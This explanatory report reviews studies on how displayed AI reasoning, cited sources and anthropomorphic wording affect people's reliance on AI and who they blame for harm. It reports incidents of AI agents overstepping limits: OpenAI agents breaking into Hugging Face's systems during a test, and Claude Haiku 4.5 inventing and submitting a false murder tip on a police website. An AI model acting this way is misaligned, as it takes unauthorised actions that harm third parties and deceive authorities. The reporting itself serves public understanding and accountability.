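The best evidence for showing reasoning to experts comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning toward a single diagnosis.

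Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points over the group with a bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points over the group with the list. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to physicians being better able to spot the model's errors when they can follow its reasoning. The rates at which radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's only partly support that explanation. The ranges in the table cover outputs with correct and incorrect explanations.

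| What the radiologists saw | Matched the model when it was right | Matched the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |
| Ranked list (first entry) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |

Radiologists did not reject more wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw only a diagnosis. They did follow more of the right ones, and the model was also right more often in this format (80% of cases, compared with 75%). Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern when high school graduates saw reasoning traces. The radiologists also followed right diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was mistaken (94.0%) as when it was correct (90.8%), so flawed reasoning rarely stopped them from following a diagnosis they could confirm from the scan.

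Spitzer and colleagues tried in two ways to separate the effect of the explanation format from the model's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. It had no significant advantage when they kept only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed the cases in which the format could matter most.

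The ranked list did far worse when its first entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five options makes it harder to think of a sixth. The first entry was also wrong more often than the diagnoses in the other formats, so the groups did not face quite the same errors. Even so, offering experts alternatives doesn't automatically make them more critical.

Cited sources can have a similar effect to reasoning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer each question alone, then see an AI's answer with its sources, rate whether each source supported it and give a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the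 AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves rated which cases were supported. A physician already persuaded by the AI's answer might have read the sources generously. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that experts resist wrong advice mainly when they see that the answer conflicts with its evidence.

Other medical studies have mixed results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, AI suggestions raised clinicians' accuracy on kidney cases from 37.2% to 57.5% and rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so these clinicians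 probably made more errors by not following correct suggestions than by following wrong ones. The trial did not compare formats, so the improvement cannot be attributed to displayed reasoning.

### How often do users question an answer?

Unlike most participants in these experiments, chatbot users decide for themselves whether to question an answer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users replied to chatbot answers in two large collections of real conversations, WildChat and ShareChat, the latter made up of chats that users had shared publicly. Users replied 368,644 times to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, they checked the answer, for instance by asking for a source, or challenged it by disputing or correcting it.

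The other 71.3% carried on without visible doubt, which Biswas and Lin label "accepting". This figure is not a rate of overreliance, because chat logs don't show whether a user clicked on sources or visited other websites. Someone who looks up two medicines elsewhere, finds that the chatbot was right and asks the next question is recorded as accepting the answer unchecked. The analysis also covers only answers that received a reply, so it misses anyone who found a mistake and left. Biswas and Lin did not measure whether the answers were right, so some of the challenges may have been mistaken.

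A language model labeled the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels. The researchers did not measure how many such replies the model missed. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 28.7%.

Users visibly questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% of the answers or more. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%). One possible reason is that users can spot a mistake when a program fails to run, without reading the reasoning. Otherwise, users had little to check. Almost a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address.

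The data don't show whether reasoning traces encourage scrutiny. In ShareChat, traces were more strongly associated with challenges than with checks, while in WildChat they were more strongly associated with checks. The two collections contain different models and users, which could explain the reversal.

### Knowing what should be there

Whether people notice mistakes can depend heavily on what they already know. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 177 people learning introductory statistics a chatbot that sometimes made planted factual errors. The learners also had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus by reporting problems. They had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered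 errors got 25 to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who did not, so most had evidently missed the errors rather than noticed them and not reported them.

Some learners checked a chatbot's answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This method fails for beginners, who have few beliefs about the subject or mistaken ones. Other learners assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

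In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a relevant physics course judged four solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each with a brief rationale. They accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21.1% of the right ones. Measured by d', which reflects how well people tell right solutions from wrong ones, they did far better than the people who saw traces in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment (about 2.2, compared with 0.57).

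Knowledge is probably only part of the explanation. The engineering students had to judge every solution, whereas the statistics learners were trying to learn and had to decide for themselves to check. The engineering test also had only two wrong solutions, both about basic concepts. Students who used AI more often were less accurate at judging the solutions, though the study can't show why.

Experts can also miss an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. When later ratings were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones 45.5%. When the suggested rating was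 correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time.

Readers' knowledge may matter most for noticing omissions, since only a reader who knows what a complete argument requires can see that a part is missing. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians view diagnostic reasoning by language models, attributes much of their skepticism to not seeing how the evidence behind a diagnosis was gathered, which a layperson might not think to ask about.

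Omissions also appear to be common. *Critical or Compliant?* found that they were the most frequent flaw in unedited reasoning from six models. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations of medical reasoning traces. The most common included ending the search for causes too soon and settling on a diagnosis before ruling out others, while invented information was rare. Models therefore produce the errors readers notice best, contradictions and inventions, less often than omissions.

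Telling readers what to look for might help them notice mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* tested this with an AI model as the reader. The model found 31% of the omissions when it was asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, as the human participants were. When given definitions of the three kinds of error, it found 79% with no more false alarms. When told to look specifically for missing premises, it found 90% but also faulted half of the sound reasoning. The paper did not test the definitions on people. They missed more of the omissions when the text sounded confident, so they might need the definitions most then.

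## Who is held responsible when a system described as thinking causes harm?

Critics of anthropomorphic language worry that when a system causes harm, describing it as thinking or deciding will lead readers to blame the system and excuse the people who made or operated it. For example, a newspaper might report that "the AI decided to reject the patient's claim" but not mention anyone at the insurance company that bought the software, set its limits and let it reject claims without review.

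The worry is that describing a system as thinking will lead people to blame the system more and its maker or operator less. Either can happen without the other, because blame isn't a fixed sum. A reader may decide that an insurer's software behaved badly and still hold the insurer fully responsible.

The example also uses a human verb for the system and leaves out the insurer. "The claim was rejected" also leaves out the insurer, but it doesn't attribute thought to anything. If an experiment finds that wording like the example's shifts blame, the cause could be either the attribution of thought or the omission of the insurer.

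### Leaving a person out of the sentence

The clearest evidence that people assign blame differently when a description omits who caused the harm comes from an experiment about a human accident. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe this experiment by the psychologists Fausey and Boroditsky. Some participants read that Mrs. Smith, reaching for a napkin, "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". Others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited as she reached. Participants who read the first version blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Tonković and colleagues replicated the result in 2022.

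Petersen and Almor tested whether something similar happens when a text makes an AI system the agent. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model from the company Health A.I. It recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, and several people were hospitalized and one died. In the agent version, the model "tried to provide" good advice "based on what it knew" but "made an error". In the instrument version, the company created the model, which "was designed to" give good advice, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it.

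Of 157 students, 122 completed the study and remembered the story well enough to be included in the analysis. They used a 100-point scale to rate how responsible the AI, the company and the patients each were.

| Average responsibility | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The average responsibility ratings barely differ between versions, and the company's is slightly higher when the text makes the AI the agent, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor had predicted. They consider the averages uninformative because many students chose 0, 50 or 100, so they used a regression that depends only on the order of the ratings and accounted for students' self-reported experience with AI. In this analysis, students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version (p = 0.032 for the interaction).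 Petersen and Almor also report that this version lowered the responsibility assigned to the company among all students, and most of all among experienced ones. They conclude that agentive wording is dangerous because it can lead people to hold companies less responsible.

The result for the company is less certain than that conclusion suggests. In the published model, the effect of the wording and its interaction with experience have opposite signs, so the effect should weaken or reverse as experience grows, not strengthen. The researchers also compared several models and kept the one that fitted best, which tends to make chance patterns look significant. The "experienced" students were mostly beginners, since the median experience rating was 10 out of 100. However, groups of 57 and 65 people are too small to rule out a real ten-point difference in the AI's average rating.

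The texts may have weakened the test. Both end with families preparing a lawsuit against Health A.I., which reminds every reader whom to hold responsible, and neither mentions the company when the harmful advice appears. The experiment therefore compares two ways of describing the AI's role, and doesn't show what happens when a writer names the company instead of the AI, as the candle experiment named Mrs. Smith.

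### An artist, a technologist and a portrait

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine learning program, for $432,500. Christie's said the portrait "was created by an artificial intelligence". The art collective Obvious, which had selected, printed and sold the image, received all the money, although it had apparently reused code published by Robbie Barrat, a teenage programmer. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments based on the sale.

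In one study, people read a story about AI-generated art and rated how human-like the AI seemed. Those who gave above-median ratings also held the AI more responsible (4.75 on average, compared with 3.03 for the others). They didn't hold the artist less responsible, and they assigned more responsibility to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. People who saw the AI as more human-like therefore tended to blame or credit more parties. Part of this pattern may only mean that some people give high ratings to everything.

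In the other experiment, with about 320 people, Epstein and colleagues varied how they described the AI. Some participants read about a tool that an artist used, and others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. The story ended with either a successful auction or a fine for breaking copyright law.

Participants who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less responsible, as critics would expect, but they also held the technologist more responsible. Judging from the reported statistics, each shift was modest, at about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When dividing $400,000 in proceeds or fines among the humans, they gave the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one. The effects on the AI, the artist and the technologist did not differ detectably between the successful auction and the fine.

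Describing the AI as an agent thus partly excused the person who used it, but not the person who built it. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic both builds and uses AI, so the two shifts might offset each other. Participants in both groups still considered the artist the most accountable of the humans.

Epstein and colleagues point out that their texts differed in behavior as well as vocabulary, with the AI artist acting more independently than the tool. Such behavior may strongly affect how people assign responsibility. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human who set a harmless goal and an AI that used illegal means to reach it. They rated the AI higher than the human on both causality and blame. The AI's choice of means in the story is enough to explain these ratings, without any misleading verb.

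### Why do the results differ?

Hou and colleagues, by contrast, found that reading several pages that described AI with human verbs did not change where people ranked developers in responsibility for harm. This may be because the study collected rankings, which are less sensitive than the separate ratings used by Petersen and Almor and by Epstein and colleagues.

Ratings don't reliably show that a system's description affects how much people blame it. Dorsch and Deroy's participants blamed driving software almost equally whether a text called it "trustworthy" or "reliable". *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* reports an experiment in which wrong medical advice cost a user money. The adviser was a human, an AI described in humanized terms, or an AI described in mechanical terms. Participants' judgments did not differ significantly between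 the two descriptions of the AI, but they did differ between the human and AI advisers.

The vividness of the case also doesn't explain much of the difference between these findings. Petersen and Almor's story includes a death, but Epstein and colleagues found shifts in responsibility even when the outcome was a copyright fine or a profitable sale. The experiment on medical advice described a concrete loss and found no effect of wording.

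Wording may matter more when it describes the event that people are judging. Hou and colleagues' participants read general articles about AI and then judged separate short cases, whereas the other experiments altered the story being judged. A verb could affect how someone pictures a particular accident without changing their general views on who should be held responsible for AI. Hou and colleagues also treated the developer and the deployer as one party, so opposite shifts in responsibility, like those for the artist and the technologist, could have canceled out.

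The results for blame resemble those for trust, where people responded more to claims about a system than to verbs. Epstein and colleagues, whose text gave the AI a more independent role, found the clearest shifts in blame. A proper test would keep the events the same and separately vary the verb and whether the text mentions human involvement. One group could read that the AI "decided" to reject an insurance claim, and another that the claim's score fell below a limit. Half of each group would also read that the insurer had set the limit and switched off human review. If critics are right about the verb, "decided" should reduce blame for the insurer even among people who have read what the insurer did.

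People may blame software even when it is described in plain vocabulary. *Who's to Blame?*, from Neuroscience News, reports that participants in one study held AI driving assistants partly responsible for what happened, although they agreed that the assistants were only tools. They did not assign such responsibility to a navigation instrument without AI.

Using AI doesn't necessarily protect a person from blame. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. British participants blamed people more for harmful text produced with a language model than for harmful text written without one. Epstein and colleagues mention the "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on whoever is closest to the failure, such as the airline employee at the desk when a flight is canceled. If an account of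 the harm leaves out the developer, people could therefore blame a user or a junior employee instead of the machine.

### Public blame and legal liability

Courts hold people and organizations liable, and they can't make a chatbot pay damages, even if survey participants assign it half of the blame. A company therefore gains little in court by claiming that its software acted alone.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is the best-known example. The airline's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, but another page on the airline's website said he couldn't. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for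 its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The tribunal also found that the customer had relied on the chatbot reasonably, since he had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. An experimenter would have recorded his decision as overreliance, but that doesn't settle whether he was at fault. The airline's account of the chatbot did little to change the legal question, though a small-claims decision like this one doesn't bind other courts.

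In a much larger case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. An AI safety group sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). California also sued on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). That allegation is about what the company did or failed to do before the agents acted, so California doesn't have to show that the agents decided or intended anything.

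Descriptions of a system could still affect such a case by bearing on what was foreseeable. A company might argue that it couldn't have predicted what an autonomous agent would choose to do. The other side could answer that anyone who sells a system for its ability to find its own methods should expect some of those methods to be unwelcome. Wording might also influence jurors, since Fausey and Boroditsky's participants held Mrs. Smith liable for more money when she was the agent of the sentence. But jurors hear both sides, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case together, while the participants in these experiments judged a short text alone.

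### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," and mentioned a person seen near the scene. The model had invented all of it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

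The company, the press and the police used different grammatical subjects when they described these events. Nobody measured how their readers assigned blame, so the comparison only illustrates a writer's choices.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) makes the model the grammatical subject when it describes misbehavior, as in "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website", and the company the subject when it describes the response, as in "We have briefed the White House". In a passage quoted by ABC News, the report states that "Claude was instructed never to log in" or make purchases, but that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Neither clause identifies the person who wrote the instructions and left that gap.

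Most news reports about the false homicide tip made the model the grammatical subject. Fortune and ABC News both write that an Anthropic model "submitted a false tip", which at least identifies the company. Other outlets chose a different subject. CBS News used the website in its headline, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Wilson (2026) used the tip in hers, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, which mentions neither Anthropic nor anyone else who might be responsible for sending the tip.

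Descriptions of the delay in telling the police show how easily a sentence can blame a model for a company's omission. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, writes that Anthropic waited before informing the police. But the article's description, which search engines may display, says that the model submitted the tip "and didn't inform them for months". A reader who sees only the description would think the model had failed to report itself. Landymore also likens the model to "an unscrupulous prankster", which suggests a motive that nobody has shown.

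In their statement, the police described the system as the one that deceived them, "an AI system presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person", but still held its maker responsible. "The company must strengthen its safeguards", they said, and technology companies must prevent "their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement". This is what one would expect if blaming a system doesn't necessarily reduce the blame placed on its maker.

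Naming the company instead of the model in every sentence would be no more accurate, because "Anthropic submitted a false tip" suggests that an employee meant to mislead the police. Freire and colleagues offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that can act with some autonomy toward goals that people have set, without implying that it has human-like motives or moral responsibility. An account consistent with this term would attribute each action to the party that took it: Anthropic ran the model on live websites without forbidding it to submit forms, the model generated and sent a false tip, and Anthropic took more than two months to find it.

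## How should labs and interface designers describe what models do?

A model's maker has to choose what word to display while the model generates a reasoning trace, and anyone reporting on harm the model caused has to choose verbs for what it did. Some researchers would replace mental verbs with technical ones. Others would keep the familiar words but explain them, adjust how human-like a system seems to suit its task, or leave the wording alone and give users better ways to check answers. A designer could combine these approaches, but they have different drawbacks, and some are supported by much more evidence than others.

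### Replacing mental verbs

Nanna Inie, who led the trust experiment with 16 invented products, also wrote *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (2026) with Zukerman and the linguist Emily Bender. The paper, published in *First Monday*, makes one of the fullest cases for replacing anthropomorphic language. It sorts this language into eight categories and suggests substitutes. The examples below come from Glessmer's (2026) summary, *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*.

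| Category | Usual wording | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition and its products | speech recognition | automatic transcription |
| Cognition and its products | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Communication | answer | output |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
| Biological metaphor | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

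The advice is to avoid words of emotion, such as "struggles", when describing a model. Inie, Zukerman and Bender treat names of human roles, such as "tutor", as overclaims that describe what a developer might wish to build.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that describing software in mental terms exaggerates what it can do and hides the people who build and use it. They recommend describing what people use a system to do, so a writer would call a model "good for" summarizing letters instead of "good at" it. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, argue in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that human verbs also help large technology companies control the debate over regulation, so writers should make clear that these systems are products.

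Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* gives a reason to avoid such terms that would hold even if they had no effect on trust. A regulator reading a rule about software that "sees" or "recognizes" can't tell what the software is supposed to do. "AI makes a decision" is just as unclear, because it can mean that the software produced an output or that someone chose to act on it.

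Some substitutes in the table, such as "automatic transcription", only change how the software is described. Others, such as "The students used ChatGPT", also make people the subject of the sentence. There is little reason to expect much from new verbs alone, since Inie's own experiment and the one by Hou and colleagues both found almost no effect. Some evidence supports naming the people involved, but it comes mainly from the candle experiment, which wasn't about AI.

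Bender and Inie also cite research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". This suggests that a technology's name can affect how competent people think it is. But a reader could reasonably assume that a statistical model is a different and simpler product, so the finding doesn't show that "think" has the same effect as "artificial intelligence".

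### What plain wording costs

Technical paraphrases are often long. In June 2026, Bender and Inie suggested calling an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" in a wording guide published in the newsletter of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. That phrase would be hard to repeat in a newspaper article and even harder to fit on a phone screen.

The paraphrases may also be harder to understand. "The model generates intermediate tokens" is accurate but means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what a token is. "The model works through the problem first" at least explains why the answer is delayed. Bender and Inie acknowledge that technical descriptions mean little to the average user, but argue that journalists and researchers still have to find wording that is both clear and accurate.

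A technical verb can also leave out as much as a mental one. Freire and colleagues point out that replacing "learned" with "was trained" is not enough, because readers still can't tell who chose the training data or what the developers optimized.

Some people defend human terms because these terms match how the public already thinks about AI. Deroy (2023) rejects this argument in *The Ethics of Terminology*, in her discussion of official phrases such as "trustworthy AI". Her objection is reasonable, since a familiar word can still be wrong, but it doesn't show that readers would understand a replacement.

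Researchers could settle much of this with a comprehension test: give one group an account in mental wording and another the same account in technical wording, then ask both what the software did, who was responsible for its settings and what it might do next. The wording experiments described so far measured trust, opinions and blame instead. Hou and colleagues quizzed people on the articles, but used the quiz to exclude inattentive readers.

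Wording that avoids human terms can make a capable system sound weaker than it is. Someone who knows Claude only as software that predicts text would hardly expect it to fill out and submit a police form. "The agent looks for ways to complete its task" uses more human language but gives a better warning. Removing such verbs from safety documents could leave readers less prepared for what the system might do next.

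Plain descriptions might also lead people to dismiss good answers. The closest evidence is an experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues, in which a video explaining how a model generates text barely changed how often people agreed with Theta. A technical label without that explanation might have a different effect.

### Keeping the words and explaining them

Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as useful shorthand if the writer says explicitly how far they apply and distinguishes comparisons of function from claims about underlying capacities. For example, a company could keep the label "Thinking" and explain that it means the model is generating text it will use to produce the answer.

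An explanation can only help people who see it. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni describe another difficulty, which they call strategic polysemy, in a philosophical essay. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), terms such as "chain-of-thought" and "introspection" are used in a narrow technical sense and a broad human one at the same time. A company can then advertise in the broad sense and, if challenged, say it meant the narrow one. A definition in the documentation makes that defense easier unless the advertising uses the word in the same way.

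Some evidence suggests that explanations affect people more than labels do. Dorsch and Deroy's participants seem to have responded more to the definition they read than to the label, and the video on how models generate text made viewers more alert to contradictions. Neither study tested a one-line explanation under a label, which is all most interfaces have room for.

Freire and colleagues describe three methods from the philosopher Jonathan Birch for reminding users what a chatbot is. A product could give a short introduction before first use. It could regularly invite users to change the chatbot's personality, as players do with video game characters, so that users notice that someone designed it. Or the chatbot could periodically break character and state that it is an AI system playing a conversational role. All three methods interrupt the user, and Freire and colleagues doubt that such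 reminders are enough.

Comparing a model to something other than a person might partly explain what it does. Calling it a "library" draws attention to the human writing it depends on, while "junior scientist" suggests initiative and professional standards. But a library doesn't rearrange its books into new claims, so that comparison can mislead too. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue that interface designers rely too heavily on the human metaphor, and they propose a range of alternatives.

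### Human-likeness as a setting

Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, think that research on anthropomorphism has concentrated too much on its risks. They propose treating human-likeness as something that designers can adjust to help users reach their goals. They describe four kinds of cue:

- perceptual, such as a face or an avatar
- linguistic, such as "I", "maybe" or a polite tone
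- behavioral, such as planning a trip without being asked for each step
- cognitive, such as displays of reflection, self-correction or doubt

Each type of humanlike cue can range from low to high. Xiao and colleagues treat the cues' combined strength as one parameter, α, which designers adjust to match the system's competence. They also want designers to consider the task and the audience, so a companion app would have many cues and a code-completion tool would have few. A thinking display is a cognitive cue, and they note that such cues can suggest deliberation "even when no such process exists".

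This approach allows for the benefits of human-like cues, which can make software easier to use. Xiao and colleagues cite work on legal tools for non-experts and training simulations for teachers and students. The approach also treats a cooking assistant differently from a medical chatbot.

But a single setting can't capture the differences the experiments found. Adding a voice made a system seem more human-like, but having it say "I" did not. Warmth and competence had very different effects on trust. Two designs with the same α could therefore affect users in opposite ways. Competence also varies from one question to the next. A chatbot may be right about the first pair of medicines and wrong about the second, with the same avatar and tone both times.

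Freire and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, that designers avoid human-like cues that imply more than the system needs to work well in its setting. The rule of matching cues to competence would allow a highly accurate medical system to seem very human, but Freire and colleagues would be most cautious in medicine, because users there may rely heavily on the system and mistakes are serious. Their rule fits the evidence on overreliance better, since even an accurate system makes some mistakes, and a more human manner doesn't help users find them.

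### Helping users check the answer

Designers can also make answers easier to check without changing how they describe the model. Experiments by Shaw and Nave, which Freire and colleagues describe, show why this might matter more than any label. The 1,372 participants could consult an AI assistant on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Accurate advice improved their scores, while faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people without AI. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

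Sources are the most common aid to checking. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested how to display them. In the study, 372 American adults each wrote a short argumentative essay on a policy question, such as whether to allow heritable gene editing, with help from a chatbot that searched the web. They had to send at least four messages and cite at least four sources. The chatbot showed source details in one of four layouts: a list that users had to open, a card that appeared when they pointed at a citation, a list at the end of each reply, or a sidebar with each source next to the sentence that cited it.

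The layout had no significant effect on trust, confidence or how transparent people found the system. It did affect how a language model scored their essays for critical thinking. When the chatbot supplied few citations, people with the sidebar scored lower than people who had to open a list. As the number of citations increased, the sidebar group's scores rose relative to the other group's.

In He and Liu's published estimates, the sidebar starts 0.36 points behind on the overall score and gains 0.02 points per citation, so it breaks even at about 18 citations. Because the estimates are rounded, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 14 to 24. Conversations averaged about 26 citations, only a little past that point. The number of citations also depended on what people asked, which He and Liu did not control, so people who got more citations may have differed in other ways.

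Even with sources in view, people in He and Liu's study clicked through to one less than once per message on average in every layout, and mostly hovered over the previews. The study had no group without sources and did not record whether anyone accepted a false claim, so it can help a designer choose a layout but can't show whether sources reduce overreliance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They found that sources raised reliance on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones. Freire and colleagues caution that a citation doesn't prove that the sentence beside it came from that source.

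Designers could also show several answers to the same question. A language model picks each token partly at random, so its answers can vary, which users can't see from a single reply. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 university students one answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same color. They found no significant effect on trust or on how human-like the model seemed, but a study this small could have missed a sizable effect.

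The interviews suggest that the display affects people differently. One student who saw conflicting answers concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought that differing answers showed wide knowledge, and a third found variety more human, since a person asked ten times would also give varying answers. One student said they would not even check Google when the answers agreed.

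Agreement among answers is a poor reason to stop checking them. One of the questions was a puzzle about three girls, in which Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa, who has brothers, is the youngest in hers, so Clarissa must have an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print as an example begin by naming Keira instead. A user who went with the majority would have been wrong, although a close reader might have noticed that two of those eight answers contradict themselves by also saying that Clarissa has an elder brother.

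Designers could instead show how uncertain an answer is. Freire and colleagues imagine a banner that tells users when estimated confidence is low and recommends checking. For this to help, the estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that answers marked 70% are right about 70% of the time. A model's own phrases, such as "I'm fairly sure", may not be calibrated. The estimate must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time and marks every answer 70% is calibrated but gives users no way to tell which answers to reject. When Kim, Liao and colleagues added hedges at random, people accepted fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

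Presenting arguments for and against an answer worked well in the small exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. All these aids take time to use, and people in a hurry may ignore them.

### What companies do

Companies mostly describe their models in mental terms. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models as "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond", a line quoted in the column *I Am Begging AI Companies to Stop Naming Features After Human Processes*. The column also objects to "memories" as a name for stored facts about a user, such as his city and a fruit he hates. In 2025, Google gave developers access to summaries of Gemini's traces and called them "thought summaries". Anthropic also calls its feature "thinking".

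When Anthropic first displayed Claude's reasoning traces in February 2025, it warned that it did not know for certain whether they represented what was going on in the model. Its researchers later published hint tests that supported this doubt. Few people who read the traces will see a blog post or research paper about them, so a warning would be more useful next to the traces themselves.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has called for building only AI that doesn't claim experiences, feelings or emotions. He said that AI must not trigger human empathy by claiming to suffer, as quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is 'Dangerous'*. Separately, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its models on September 14, 2026. The draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of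 conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

The website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises a model named MAI-Thinking-1, illustrated with a thought bubble. A company can consistently object to claims of feeling and still use "thinking" for a kind of processing. Suleyman's rule against claims of feeling addresses attachment and misplaced sympathy, but it would probably do little about overreliance, since Colombatto and colleagues linked advice-taking to perceived intelligence and not to perceived feelings.

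News organizations have gone further than the companies. Since 2023, the Associated Press stylebook has advised reporters not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems, because the systems don't have thoughts or feelings but can seem to. Reporters still make the model the subject of many sentences, as they did in covering the false tip in Philadelphia, and this may be the clearest way to say what happened.

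### Three texts rewritten

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chatbot shows a status line while the model works and a reasoning summary above the answer. One answer leaves out an allergy warning, and the chain has to publish an incident report.

| Text | Mental wording | Operational wording |
|---|---|---|
| Status line | Thinking about your question… | Working. Your answer isn't ready yet. |
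| Caption for the summary | Here's how I thought it through | A second program wrote this summary of text the model generated before answering. It may leave out what determined the answer. |
| Incident report | The assistant decided that the customer didn't need an allergy warning. | The chatbot's reply omitted the allergy warning. The pharmacy had set it to send replies without review by a pharmacist. |

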